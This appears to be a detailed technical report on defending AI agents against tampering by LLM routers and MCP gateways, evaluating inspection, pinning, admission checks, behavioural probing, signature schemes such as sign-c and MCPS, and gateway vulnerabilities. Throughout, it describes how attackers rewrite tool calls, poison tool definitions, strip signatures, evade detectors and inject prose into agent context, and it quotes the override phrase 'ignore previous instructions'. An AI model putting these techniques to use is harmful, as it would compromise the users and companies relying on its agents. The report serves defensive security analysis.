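Most other experiments put the attacker in the tool server. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of attacks on MCP and where to defend against them, cites several studies in which agents accepted false but correctly formatted results from malicious servers and made bad decisions based on them. Its examples of data an attacker might alter include financial prices and the contents of code repositories. These studies are good evidence that agents trust tool results, but only indirect evidence about intermediaries, because they don't show how often a gateway or aggregator alters an honest server's results, or whether anyone would notice.

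A field study of 428 routers and two sizeable laboratory studies cover the model path. The evidence for the tool path is limited to 45 trials of one attack and a handful of demonstrations, and no published study seems to have tested working MCP gateways or aggregators for altered calls or results. With so little testing, the lack of reported cases is not a sign of safety.

The router figures also can't simply stand in for the missing ones. A router receives the developer's prompts and every tool call the model writes, while a gateway receives only the calls sent through it, so a dishonest gateway operator has less to read or alter. But the company gateway in our example holds the GitHub credential, so a call it alters can reach repositories that are closed to the developer.

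## Inspection, pinning and admission checks

A company can check the messages that reach its agents without help from model providers or tool servers. Inspection tests whether a message looks harmful, pinning tests whether a tool definition matches the approved version, and admission checks determine whether the agent may use the server and tool at all.

| Check | What it compares | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
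|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | A message with patterns of harmful content | Whether the message resembles a known kind of attack | Who wrote it, and whether anyone changed it |
| Pinning | Today's definition with a stored hash | Whether the definition has changed since approval | Whether the approved copy was honest |
| Admission | A server's identity and a tool's name with a list | Whether the company permits this server and tool | What the server sends, and which arguments a call contains |

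The bug report that the router redirected from `acme/auth` to `acme/website` would pass all three checks. It reads like an ordinary bug report, the definition of `create_issue` is unchanged, and the company permits both the tool and the server. These results are all correct, but every tool call is a new message, and none of the checks shows who produced it.

### The case for a central gateway

Supporters of gateways want to run these checks in one place. Microsoft's draft specification compares its gateway to a network firewall. Every tool call and every result passes through the gateway, which checks calls and results independently.

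The gateway checks each tool call against a list of forbidden tools, then a list of allowed ones. If the tool is on a third list, of sensitive tools, the gateway asks for approval and blocks the call if nobody is available to give it. Finally, it checks that the agent has not used up its quota of calls. The gateway scans results for imitation system instructions, phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", credentials, personal data, and web addresses containing sensitive data. Administrators choose whether it blocks a suspicious result, removes the suspicious part, or only logs the result.

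A gateway gives the company one place to set rules and keep records, and it covers even agents that developers have just installed. If a component fails, the gateway denies the request. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* lists central control of keys and costs among the reasons companies use LiteLLM, a gateway between agents and models. A gateway can also stop harm that doesn't involve tampering. If the model pastes a password into a bug report, the message is authentic, so only inspection will catch the leak.

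Two details of Microsoft's draft fall short of its principles, though both look easy to fix. Microsoft promises "zero-trust by default", but the default list of allowed tools is empty, and an empty list allows everything. The draft also requires an alarm when a tool's name is within two edits of the name of a tool on another server. The "github" and "jira" servers both offer `create_issue`, and identical names are zero edits apart, so a literal implementation would report this legitimate pair as an attack.

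InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production* gives the gateway a smaller role. It describes four layers of control (safe execution, management infrastructure, outbound trust and semantic integrity) and argues for "enforcement beyond the gateway at the earliest trustworthy control points". For the redirected bug report, the control point would have to come before the router, because the call is already wrong when it reaches the company gateway.

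### The gateway as a target

A gateway can inspect only what reaches it. If the operator of the "github" server puts a proxy in front of it, the company gateway receives the proxy's output and cannot determine what the server sent. A gateway's own reports also don't prove that it is uncompromised, because an intruder who controls it can report that every check passed and write a matching audit log. Microsoft's draft adds message authentication codes, but an intruder with the gateway's key can produce valid codes for altered messages.

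A central gateway also collects the company's keys and traffic in one place, which makes it worth attacking. LiteLLM, which can act as a gateway to MCP tools as well as a router, had security problems in 2026.

According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious versions that appeared on PyPI in March, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, sent the secrets they found to a domain that imitated LiteLLM's own. LiteLLM believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner it ran in its build process. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how the company discovered the malicious code, which it was the first to report to PyPI.

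Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says PyPI quarantined them about 40 minutes after the first upload at 10:39 UTC on 24 March. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* puts the quarantine at 13:38, almost three hours after the upload. In a later update, LiteLLM says the packages were gone from PyPI by 16:00, and its advice covers anyone who installed the software before then. A company checking its exposure is safest using the longest window.

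Pinning protected users of LiteLLM's official Docker image (a ready-to-run package of the software). The image fixes the version of each component it installs, so it never picked up the malicious releases. But Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, reports that attackers later used stolen GitHub tokens, in October, to push and approve malicious packages on both PyPI and Docker. Pinning keeps out later bad releases, but a company that moved its pin to a bad release would keep running the malicious code.

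Attackers could exploit CVE-2026-59822 without a malicious package. According to MITRE's *LiteLLM* (2026), the official record of the flaw, anyone could send a made-up authorization header to the gateway's MCP address before version 1.84.0. LiteLLM would find the key invalid, but a fallback meant for OAuth tokens would then replace the failed check with an empty identity and let the request through to the tools. The record rates the severity at 8.8 out of 10.

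Shriki (2026), in *Off Guard*, confirmed that the flaw was exploitable on hundreds of gateways. In a scan of roughly 3,000 internet-reachable LiteLLM installations, nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no key. The scan did not cover gateways on private networks, which are probably better protected. Shriki also describes a second flaw, in the feature that lets administrators write their own inspection rules as code. A logged-in attacker could use this feature to run any program on the machine with full privileges, and so take control of the gateway.

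Attackers have used flaws of this kind. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added LiteLLM flaws to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting at least three times in 2026. *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* (Paganini, 2026) describes one in the code that checks users' keys. Attackers exploited it within days of its disclosure, and it let them read the gateway's database and potentially change it. The Help Net Security article covers another, which let attackers inject commands. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that CISA listed a further LiteLLM flaw on 2 September.

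Docker's MCP Gateway runs tool servers in containers to isolate them from the rest of the machine, and it builds the start command partly from a label attached to the server's image. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-55887* (2026), a malicious label could add its own options to that command, and the container could then open the machine's whole file system and run code outside its isolation. Text describing a tool server could therefore compromise the gateway before any model read it. The flaw affected versions from 0.21.0 until the fix in 0.42.2. The victim had to refer to a malicious image or use a catalogue that drew on one, and neither GitLab nor Zero Day Initiative's *Docker MCP Plugin OCI Image Label Parsing Argument Injection Remote Code Execution* (2026) reports any actual attack.

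These incidents show that companies should treat a gateway with as much suspicion as any other hop, and give its credentials as few permissions as possible. They don't show that companies would be safer without gateways. Popular software attracts attention from researchers as well as attackers, and a company without a gateway would have to leave its keys on dozens of laptops, which attackers also break into. None of the advisories describes an intruder rewriting tool calls.

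### What inspection catches

Luo and colleagues tested detectors against the changes their own router made to coding agents' tool calls. They set each detector to flag at most 5% of unaltered calls.

| Detector | What it looks for | APPS changes caught | Django changes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Text that a language model finds improbable | 30% | 9% |
| Prompt-injection classifier | Text that resembles an injected instruction | 2% | 9% |
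| Policy rules | Content that breaks a written rule | 0% | 0% |
| Tool-name filter | Tools that the task should not need | 0% | 0% |

Only 58 Django fixes were altered, compared with 353 APPS solutions, so 9% is about five fixes. A detector that flagged calls at random would catch 5%, so 9% is close to useless. The django-16873 case shows why such changes are hard to detect. Its altered line uses `mark_safe`, a normal Django function, and is dangerous only because of where it appears.

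Luo and colleagues also list three defences that caught nothing because the unsafe code was in the tool call, and they examine only the prompt, the tool output or the model's text. These results are therefore little evidence of how well the defences work on the content they do examine.

The perplexity filter's 30% detection rate looks less useful in daily use because of false alarms. Suppose a router alters one tool call in every 1,000. Among 100,000 calls, the filter would catch 30 of the 100 altered ones but also flag 4,995 of the 99,900 unaltered ones. Only about one alarm in 170 would be real, and most developers would soon ignore the alarms.

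Restricting what the agent can do works better than scanning, but the agent completes fewer tasks. One such design, CaMeL, has the agent run a program with tight controls on how data moves through it. On the AgentDojo benchmark, CaMeL cut the success rate of the router's attack from 74.6% to 14.5%, but the agent's completion rate for users' tasks fell from 87.2% to 37.9%. When Luo and colleagues then had the router put its action inside the program, the attack succeeded 50.1% of the time.

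However, they overstate their case when they call altered responses "statistically indistinguishable" from honest ones. Their router prompted the model to rewrite the surrounding prose to match the altered call. They then used a statistical test to compare a sample of responses with a sample from the genuine model, and it still detected a difference in 54.2% of these runs at a 5% significance level. If honest traffic behaves as the test assumes, only about 5% of honest runs would fail. The test can't stop a bad command in time, since it needs a sample of responses and doesn't identify the altered one, but it could give a company good reason to change routers.

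Liu and colleagues, who measured the 428 routers, proposed three defences that users can install on their own side:

- A **policy gate** blocks tool calls unless a written policy allows them. It could have stopped the command in the SQLFluff experiment that downloaded and ran an unknown program. It would miss the change to `acme/website` if the policy allowed the developer to file issues in both repositories.
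- **Anomaly screening** flags responses that look unusual. It would miss a change that looks normal, such as `mark_safe`.
- An append-only **log** blocks nothing. If a router turns out to be malicious, the log helps the company find the affected sessions, but it contains the calls that the agent received and has no copy of what the model wrote.

Luo and colleagues object that these defences don't authenticate where a tool call came from, so a well-formed substitute still passes. They are right, but a policy gate is still worth having because it limits an attacker to what the company allows. If the company allows only a short list of repositories and package sources, an attacker can do much less harm than with an agent that runs everything.

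### Pinning `create_issue`

Pinning suits tool definitions because they are supposed to stay the same. When the developer approves `create_issue`, the agent writes the tool's name, description and input schema in a canonical form, with fixed field order and spacing, and stores its hash. The agent computes the hash again at every later `tools/list` and uses the tool if the hashes match. Otherwise, it blocks the tool and asks the developer.

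The outcome depends on what changed and when:

| What happened | Do the hashes match? | Is the result useful? |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway adds an instruction after approval | No | Yes, the agent blocks the altered definition |
| The team proxy starts adding the prefix `github__` | No | No, this is a false alarm |
| The server adds an optional `labels` argument | No | Partly, since the change is real but harmless |
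| The gateway had added its instruction before approval | Yes | No, the agent accepts the altered definition every time |
| The gateway later removes that instruction | No | No, the agent blocks the honest definition |

**Renaming.** Microsoft's draft avoids the false alarm by hashing only the description and the schema, but it stores each hash under the names of the tool and its server. If the proxy renames a tool to `github__create_issue`, the scanner finds no stored hash under that name and treats the tool as new. A dishonest proxy could rename a tool to avoid the comparison. A strict list of allowed tools would block the unfamiliar name, but it would also block an honest new name. The agent could instead remove the prefix before hashing, but it would need to know the proxy's naming rule.

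When the server updates the tool, someone has to compare the old and new definitions and decide whether to accept the change. Microsoft's draft gives every mismatch its highest severity, so even a spelling correction in a description would cause a critical alert. Developers who see many such alerts may start approving changes without reading them. The draft also requires the scanner to update the stored record's version number after a mismatch. If an implementation replaced the stored hashes at the same time, the changed definition would pass at the next listing without anyone's approval.

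An **altered first copy** is the most serious case because pinning never triggers an alert. Pinning assumes that the first copy was unaltered, which security engineers call trust on first use. The company could get the first copy by another route, such as connecting to the "github" server directly or asking its developers for the hash. This works only if the other route avoids the intermediary that altered the copy, and a proxy that the server's operator runs would probably be on both routes.

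A hash of the definition also does not show what the tool does when the agent calls it. The company cannot pin tool calls or results this way either, because it has no approved copy to compare with, for example, a bug report the model has just written.

### Admitting a server and its tools

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) proposes a check before an agent uses a server. Metere works for Enclawed, which sells the system, and wanted the company's agent to use Google's Gmail server without gaining access to every tool that server might offer. "Attested" here means that an approved signer has vouched for the server, not that the server has passed hardware attestation. The signature does not show which program the server runs.

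The check works as follows:

1. The server publishes a small signed document at a fixed address. The document names the server and its publisher, states how sensitive the data it handles may be, and may list the domains for which it is valid.
2. The agent's software fetches the document and confirms that it describes an MCP server and carries a signature.
3. The software looks up the signer in its own list of trusted keys, which it locks at startup. It checks that the key hasn't expired and that this signer may vouch for the stated level of sensitivity.
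4. It verifies the signature over the document's canonical form.
5. It checks that the server's level is high enough for the task and, if the document lists domains, that the agent is connected to one of them.
6. For each tool call, it looks for the tool's name on a fixed list for that server. It refuses any tool that is not on the list, whatever the server advertises.

The strict edition rejects a server that fails any step, while the open edition warns the operator and lets them decide. Both keep a log in which each entry depends on the previous entry's hash, so an auditor can detect a deleted entry.

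The last step is the most useful today because it needs no cooperation from the server. If the company lists `create_issue` and leaves out `delete_repository`, a poisoned description cannot lead the agent to delete a repository. But the list contains only tool names, so the redirected bug report still passes.

All 48 of Metere's main tests succeeded. The system denied 31 disguised tool names without sending anything over the network, rejected 12 invalid documents and accepted two valid ones. Metere then used a small language model, llama3.2, to invent attacks. It produced 27,025 distinct tool names and 14,378 forged documents, and the system denied them all. These large numbers add little evidence, because the system accepts only exact matches for tool names and the model had no signing key, so it had almost no way to succeed. Metere acknowledges that the result doesn't depend on how good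 the model is. It's more reassuring that the tests exposed a flaw in an earlier version, which had not tied documents firmly enough to their servers' domains.

Google's Gmail server, the reason for the project, doesn't go through most of the procedure because Google publishes no such document. Enclawed relies instead on its own signed connector and the list of allowed tools. In a live test, the system sent a permitted call to Gmail and blocked a forbidden one. Steps 1 to 5 will matter for public servers only if their operators start publishing the documents, so Metere wants MCP to adopt the format.

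The document also has no expiry date of its own and cannot be revoked. It contains no tool definitions, so an admitted server can change the description of `create_issue` the next day. Metere leaves such changes to a separate monitoring system.

Intermediaries add a difficulty that Metere did not test. The agent connects to the team proxy, so it would fetch the proxy's document. If the proxy passed on the "github" server's document instead, the domain check would correctly reject it, because the agent is connected to a different domain. The agent can therefore admit the proxy and still have no evidence about the server behind it. If the "github" server's document listed no domains, the proxy could present it as its own.

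### Testing how a tool behaves

Chen and colleagues built ProbeID, which tests what a tool does and ignores its description. The first of its two stages runs when the company admits a tool. ProbeID uses the tool's input schema to generate up to 512 test inputs, such as extreme values and different combinations of optional fields. It sends them to the tool and stores the responses, leaving out details that normally vary, such as timestamps.

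Before the agent relies on the tool, ProbeID picks some of the stored inputs at random, sends them again and compares the new responses with the old ones. It scores each difference from 0 (the same) to 1 (completely different) and refuses the tool if the average is too high. When several tools are presented as the right one, it picks the closest match, but makes no choice if the two best candidates are too similar.

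Chen and colleagues prove how many test inputs are enough to choose between several candidates. Suppose that there are *N* candidates including the genuine tool, that every wrong candidate's expected distance exceeds the genuine tool's by at least γ, and that the acceptable chance of error is δ. If the test inputs are independent random draws, it is enough to use

*m* > (2 / γ²) × ln(2*N* / δ)

inputs. With ten candidates, a 5% chance of error and γ = 0.5, this gives 48 inputs. Increasing the number of candidates to 100 raises it only to 67, although ProbeID must send all 67 to each candidate. Subtle differences are much more expensive to detect. With ten candidates and γ = 0.1, the formula gives 1,199.

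In a test with stored responses, ProbeID picked the genuine tool over eight impostors with the same description 95.6% of the time, while methods that relied on descriptions did little better than chance. Checking whether responses were identical worked equally well. Chen and colleagues also tested replacing a tool outright, which left no genuine copy to choose. For eight tools whose changes the test inputs could reveal, the identity check accepted 15.4% of replacements with eight inputs, 0.6% with 32 and none with 64, while ProbeID's own distance measure needed 512 inputs to reject them all.

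They also tried ProbeID in a working agent, on 16 tasks that used four servers whose tools they could replace with faulty versions.

| | Without ProbeID | With ProbeID |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that returned a wrong value | 93 of 1,476 | 20 of 1,159 |
| Tasks that received at least one wrong value | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Calls refused | 0 | 102 |

ProbeID prevented most of the wrong values, but more than half of the tasks still received at least one. The remaining errors came from two tools whose test inputs never triggered the faulty behaviour. One tool stored arrays of numbers, and its test inputs referred to arrays that nobody had created. The benchmark gave every run a perfect score for task success, with or without ProbeID, so a company that watched only this score would not have noticed the wrong values.

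Like pinning, ProbeID doesn't help if the first copy is bad, because it treats the bad behaviour as correct. It also rejects legitimate updates that change a tool's responses until someone records the new responses. It can also miss a replacement that misbehaves only occasionally. In a separate study, changes that affected one input in 20 went undetected on 14 of 22 local tools. A tool that returns the right answers while secretly copying data would pass every time.

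The tests also have to run the tool. That is fine for a unit converter, but testing `create_issue` with 512 inputs could create hundreds of junk issues. Chen and colleagues say that test inputs should go only to read-only tools or isolated copies. Testing an isolated copy of the "github" server would not show what the company gateway does to live traffic.

ProbeID addresses tools that have changed, but a dishonest gateway in front of an unchanged tool is harder to catch. The gateway can forward every test input and return the server's genuine responses. Random selection makes the test inputs harder to predict, but a gateway could still detect them because a rapid series of extreme values doesn't look much like a developer's normal work. One of the routers that Liu and colleagues caught behaved normally for 50 requests before it altered anything. A gateway could likewise pass all 512 tests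 and then redirect the next real bug report.

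## Signatures made by the model provider or tool server

Unlike a behavioural test, a signature can cover every message the agent acts on. The model provider or tool server signs its content, and the agent verifies the signature before acting. The router, the team proxy and the company gateway don't have the private key, so the agent doesn't have to trust them for the signed part, though they can still delay or discard it.

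Email has used DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) for years. The sender's domain signs selected parts of a message, and the recipient can check them no matter which mail servers relayed it. Luo and colleagues apply the same principle to model responses in a scheme called sign-c.

### Choosing what to sign

The simplest approach would be to sign the response exactly as the provider sent it, byte for byte. But an honest router may reorder fields or change the spacing:

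```
provider sends      {"name": "create_issue", "arguments": {"repo": "acme/auth"}}
router forwards     {"arguments":{"repo":"acme/auth"},"name":"create_issue"}
```

Both lines mean the same thing, but their bytes differ, so a signature on the first fails on the second.

Encrypting everything between the agent and the provider would prevent tampering, but it would also hide the name of the requested model, which the router needs to choose a provider.

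A canonical form solves the formatting problem. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS), a standard for the JSON data format shown above, sorts the fields, removes unnecessary spaces and fixes how numbers are written, so that 1.0 and 1 both become 1. But JCS keeps every field, so if a router adds its own billing figures to a response, the canonical form changes and the signature fails.

Luo and colleagues therefore use a canonical form, κ, that also drops whatever the agent does not execute. It keeps the identifier, name and arguments of each tool call, in order, and the finish reason, a code for why the model stopped writing. They tested it on 439 pairs of original and altered responses from APPS, the collection of programming exercises. A signature that left out the tool call caught no alterations, and one that covered both the tool call and the prose rejected every reformatted response.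 Only κ caught every alteration without rejecting legitimate traffic.

### How sign-c checks a tool call

Sign-c adds a signing gateway in front of the model and a small program, the shim, beside the agent. The agent and the model's interface stay as they are. In the login-bug example, one turn works as follows:

1. The agent writes a request *q*. The shim signs it and sends it to the router.
2. The router reads the model's name and forwards the request. The signing gateway checks the shim's signature and passes the request to the model.
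3. The model returns a response whose structured part is *c*. The signing gateway computes the binding *b* = ⟨*s*, *t*, H(κ(*q*)), H(κ(*c*))⟩, where *s* identifies the session, *t* is the turn number and H is a hash function. It signs *b*, which gives the signature σ.
4. The router returns the response, which now contains *c*′. The shim recomputes the binding from its own copy of the request and the *c*′ it received.
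5. The shim passes the tool call to the agent only if σ is a valid signature on *b* and *b* = ⟨*s*, *t*, H(κ(*q*)), H(κ(*c*′))⟩. Otherwise it rejects the response with an error that identifies the part that failed.

If the router changes `acme/auth` to `acme/website`, H(κ(*c*′)) no longer matches, and the router cannot sign a new binding. The turn number stops the router from replaying a genuine call from an earlier turn, and the request hash stops it from altering the developer's question and returning the model's genuine answer to the altered version. If the model refuses, its list of tool calls is empty, so any call the router inserts also fails verification.

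Sign-c also has an optional encryption layer, which hides the body of each message but leaves the model's name readable. Tool definitions travel in the body of the request, so this layer should stop the router from rewriting `create_issue` after the developer has approved it. The router also can't provide any service that depends on the content, such as filtering prompts or translating between providers' formats.

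### When the router removes the signature

A router that can't forge a signature can delete it and act as if the provider had never signed. This is a stripped-signature attack, and it works against any agent that treats signatures as optional. The shim must therefore know in advance that the provider signs and which public key the provider uses. The shim can't safely learn this through the router, which could supply its own key.

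If the shim can reach the provider's domain directly, it fetches the key and the signing policy over TLS from a fixed address there. If all traffic has to pass through the router, the key and policy are included in the shim's signed installation package. Browsers similarly come with a built-in list of websites that they contact only over HTTPS.

| What the router does | What the shim finds |
|---|---|
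| Deletes the signature, or reports that the provider does not sign | No signature, although the policy requires one |
| Alters the call and signs it with another key | An invalid signature |
| Sends the request to a different provider | A signature that doesn't match the stored key |
| Refuses to forward the response | Nothing, so the user notices an outage |

This protection depends on where the shim came from. A customer who downloads it from the router's own website may get a version with the wrong key, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge. The protection also blocks some honest behaviour, such as a router switching to a backup provider during an outage. The keys would not match, so the company would have to store the keys of every provider it is willing to use.

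It is harder to tell whether the shim would catch a switch to a cheaper model from the same provider, because the signed part of the response does not include the model's name. The shim would catch it if the provider had a separate key for each model, or if the request hash covered the model's name. Luo and colleagues specify the canonical form for responses but not for requests.

### How far the tests go

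Sign-c rejected all 353 altered APPS solutions and all 58 altered Django fixes that Luo and colleagues replayed. It accepted all 694 honest responses from AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday agent tasks. If those 694 were a random sample of all traffic, the true false-rejection rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. The more serious limit is that all the responses passed through one router program, new-api, and the only reformatting tested was reordered fields and changed spacing.

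Luo and colleagues did not test streaming, in which a response arrives in fragments that the router may reassemble, or conversion between providers' formats. Both are routine. OpenAI's older chat format, which many routers imitate, stores a tool call's arguments as a text string, while Anthropic's stores them as a structured object, and the two use different codes for why a response ended. A signature stays valid after conversion only if both versions have the same canonical form.

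Sign-c adds negligible latency. It added a median of 2.97 milliseconds per call, including 1.96 milliseconds from the signing gateway. That is 0.0167% of the model's median response time of 17.8 seconds. Signing and checking the request takes about another 0.16 milliseconds.

On AgentDojo, sign-c cut the success rate of the router's attack from 74.6% to zero. The agent completed 80.9% of users' tasks, compared with 87.2% when there was neither an attack nor a defence. Most of the drop came from tasks that use Slack, the workplace messaging service, and two of the four task areas had no drop. Each condition ran only once, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

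### What the router can do with unsigned prose

Sign-c does not sign the prose in a response, so a router could replace the model's summary with advice to paste a command into a terminal, and some developers would follow it.

The agent also sends the altered prose back to the model on the next turn, as part of the conversation so far. The shim signs this request because it is exactly what the agent wrote. The model then reads the router's words as its own earlier statement. This is a form of prompt injection, and the provider's signature on any resulting tool call would be valid. Luo and colleagues did not test this attack. The encryption layer should prevent it, since authenticated encryption exposes any change to the body.

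Some agents run code that the model writes in its text response instead of in a tool call. For these agents, the canonical form would also have to cover that code.

### Signed definitions and messages in MCPS

Sign-c protects a tool call only until it reaches the shim, and it does not protect what the "github" server publishes. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026), an Internet-Draft last updated in August, proposes signatures for the path to the tools. A server receives a "passport", a signed certificate that ties its public key to its web address. The server can then sign each tool definition and each message.

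To sign a tool's definition, the server puts the tool's name, description, input schema and, optionally, its author's address into JCS form and signs the result. The agent verifies the signature and pins the definition's hash so that it notices later changes.

The signature does not cover the date of signing, so an intermediary could deliver last year's tool definition, with its valid signature, under today's date. An agent that had pinned the newer version would notice the change, but a new user would not. Sharif describes the signature as covering the full tool object, but it also leaves out the output schema that MCP tools can have. An intermediary could add text to that schema without breaking the signature.

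Each signed message in MCPS carries a timestamp and a random value that the sender never reuses, and the receiver rejects old or repeated messages. The signature covers the entire MCP message, so it fails when the team proxy strips the prefix from `github__create_issue`. The passport check also fails, because the agent must confirm that the passport's address matches the server it connected to, which is the proxy. The proxy would have to sign a new message with its own key, and the "github" server couldn't use that signature to verify what the agent wrote. Message signatures in MCPS therefore suit direct connections, or intermediaries that forward messages unchanged.

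### A signed `create_issue` with a new name

Definitions can travel further, but renaming breaks their signatures too. Suppose that the "github" server signs this object:

```json
{
  "author_origin": "https://github-tools.example",
  "description": "Open a new issue in a GitHub repository",
  "inputSchema": { "...": "..." },
  "name": "create_issue"
}
```

Once the team proxy changes the tool's name to `github__create_issue`, the signature fails verification, just as it would if the proxy had added a malicious instruction to the description.

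The proxy can avoid this by leaving the signed original untouched and sending the new name beside it:

```json
{
  "alias": "github__create_issue",
  "original": {
    "tool": {
      "name": "create_issue",
      "description": "Open a new issue in a GitHub repository",
      "inputSchema": { "...": "..." }
    },
    "tool_signature": { "...": "..." }
  }
}
```

The agent then does the following:

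1. It looks up the key and address that it has stored for the prefix `github`.
2. It uses the key to verify the signature on the original, and compares the signed author's address with the stored one.
3. It checks that the alias consists of the prefix, a double underscore and the signed name.
4. It gives the model the alias, together with the description and schema from the signed original, and ignores any other text from the proxy.

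The key must be tied to the prefix because the "jira" server also signs a tool called `create_issue`. If the agent accepted any trusted key, the proxy could put Jira's definition under GitHub's name. The last step is just as important, because the signature would protect nothing if the agent verified one copy of the description and showed the model another.

This arrangement is a sketch, not part of MCPS, so the makers of agents and aggregators would have to agree on a format. It also departs from the draft's recommendation to compare the author's address with that of the server delivering the tool, because here the proxy delivers the tool and the addresses would not match. Sharif lets authors omit the address when they want other servers to distribute their tools, which avoids the mismatch but removes a useful check.

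The same idea would work for tool calls. The agent could sign the original name and the arguments, and the proxy could use the alias to route the call and then discard the alias. The "github" server could then detect a proxy that changed `acme/auth` to `acme/website`. An aggregator that shortens descriptions can't use this method because it has to change the signed text.

### Who vouches for a key

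All of this assumes that the agent knows which key belongs to the "github" server. In MCPS, a "trust authority" issues the passports, much as certificate authorities do for websites, and any organisation may run one. The draft defines five levels of trust:

| Level | What it requires |
|---|---|
| L0 | No verification. Passports that a server signs for itself always count as L0 |
| L1 | Signed messages, and a passport from any authority |
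| L2 | Signed messages, and a passport from an authority that the verifier has chosen to trust |
| L3 | L2, plus signed tool definitions and proof that the server controls its address |
| L4 | L3, plus authentication of both sides, live checks for cancelled passports, and a security audit |

L3 is the lowest level that reliably protects `create_issue`. Below it, tool signatures are optional, so a gateway could remove the signature and the agent would accept the unsigned definition if it had no earlier copy to compare it with. What L1 adds is also unclear, because under another part of the draft a passport from an unknown authority counts as L0. Even L3 establishes only that someone controls a web address, so a lookalike of GitHub's domain could pass.

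*SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared registry instead. Every user, agent, tool server and model registers, provides evidence about itself and receives a 32-character identity code. A separate service then issues a credential containing the code and a reference to a public key. Agents and tool servers authenticate each other with these credentials. Each tool call also carries a "security context", which records who delegated the task, how risky it is and how sensitive the data are. A policy engine uses this context to allow or refuse the call.

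SMCP covers more than MCPS does, but it provides weaker evidence that an answer came from the tool server. Either the tool service or a security gateway can sign a result, and a gateway's signature would not show what the tool server wrote. SMCP also relies on the registry to check that tool descriptions are authentic, and its sample description has no signature that an agent could verify for itself. Hou and colleagues illustrate the design with examples and report no measurements.

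A company with a few dozen servers may not need an authority. Assay's draft *Tool Signing Specification v1* (2026) puts a signature in an extra field of the tool definition, and the user lists trusted keys in a policy file. Users can also accept a key embedded in the definition, but an intermediary could replace both that key and the signature.

Bernstein's *MCP server signing and supply-chain scan* describes a working system in which a publisher signs a server's name, version and package hash. Bernstein refuses a server whose publisher is not on the user's list, even if the signature is valid. But when an existing installation first adopts the check, it only logs a warning and still loads the server, so an attacker who stripped the signature would trigger only that warning. The signature covers the package but not the definitions the running server sends.

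### What a valid signature doesn't prove

A malicious server can still sign a poisoned definition, and Sharif warns implementers not to take a valid signature as evidence that a tool is safe. A valid signature still helps assign blame, because only someone with the server's key could have signed the poisoned text.

Message authentication codes don't prove who sent a message when a gateway also has the key. Microsoft's draft requires keys of at least 256 bits, which prevents outsiders from guessing the key but doesn't constrain a gateway that already has it.

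A milder version of this problem affects the evidence for sign-c. Luo and colleagues signed responses with their own gateway, not a model provider's. They say that a provider's signer would do the same work, which is a reasonable way to estimate the overhead. But a signature proves that a provider's model wrote the call only if the provider holds the key.

Signatures also don't guarantee delivery. If the router withholds the model's response, the developer notices that the agent has stopped, but omissions on the tool path are easier to hide. The team proxy can leave `create_issue` out of the tool list, and the other tools' signatures will still be valid because each covers only one tool's definition. The proxy can also withhold the result of a successful call, so the agent may try again and file the bug twice.

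MCPS and sign-c only partly limit how long an intermediary can delay a message. By default, MCPS accepts a message up to five minutes old and allows another minute for clock differences, so an intermediary could hold a message for about six minutes and then pass it on unchanged. The binding in sign-c contains a turn number but no time, so a late response to the current turn would pass the check.

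### Adoption by December 2026

A provider could adopt Sign-c without waiting for the rest of the industry. It would need one key pair and one signature per response, and its own customers would benefit immediately. Luo and colleagues suggest sending the signature in a response header, `X-Model-Signature`, and publishing the key on the provider's domain. However, the signature they describe would cover only H(κ(*c*)). A standard should also keep the session, turn and request hash in the signed data, or a router could reuse an old signed call.

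No major model provider is known to have adopted such a scheme. Liu and colleagues found none enforcing cryptographic integrity in April 2026, and Luo and colleagues also report that providers attached no verifiable integrity tags to their responses. Those observations are more than six months old, so a provider may have adopted one since.

Model Context Protocol (2026) lists the changes in the July 2026 version of MCP, and none of them adds signatures to messages or tool definitions. As of 28 November, no title in MCP's list of enhancement proposals was about such signatures either.

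The July version of MCP also made MCPS harder to adopt by removing MCP's opening handshake. MCPS uses that handshake to agree on its settings, after which both sides sign a hash of what they exchanged so that an intermediary can't turn off the protection unnoticed. Sharif's August draft came about three weeks after the removal but still depends on the handshake. Sharif could probably move the settings into the capability fields that now accompany every request. Even without a handshake, a client that requires a minimum trust level would detect missing signatures, much as the shim does in sign-c.

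MCPS has no official backing so far. The IETF lists the first version, which Sharif submitted in March 2026, as an individual draft outside any of its publication streams. Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a Security Interest Group that vets security proposals and passes them to the responsible working group, so MCPS could still be adopted into MCP.

That route will probably be slow. The Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap, updated on 16 November, lists agent identity and Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) as its security priorities. DPoP lets a program prove that it holds the key belonging to its access token. This makes stolen tokens less useful, but it doesn't sign tool definitions or results. Proposals outside the priority areas wait longer and must meet a higher standard. The next release is due on 30 March 2027, and its review window closes in mid-January.

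## Verifying intermediaries that must read or change messages

A signature from the origin covers only what the origin wrote. The "github" server can sign its definition of `create_issue`, but it cannot sign the team proxy's merged list of GitHub and Jira tools, because the proxy creates that list. If the company gateway removes a password from a tool result, the server's signature no longer matches, and sending the signed original alongside the redacted result would reveal the password. A router that converts a response from one provider's format to another's may also produce a message that the provider never wrote.

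The agent can handle such changes in two ways. It can demand proof of which program handled the message and rely on someone having read that program's code. Or it can require each intermediary to record its changes so that the agent can check them itself.

### Running the router in an enclave

In June 2026, Xie and colleagues described AEGIS, a router whose operator cannot read or alter the traffic. It uses an enclave, an area that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and its administrator. When a program is loaded, the hardware computes a hash of it, called the measurement, and can sign an attestation containing that hash. A client that has the right measurement can then check which program is running.

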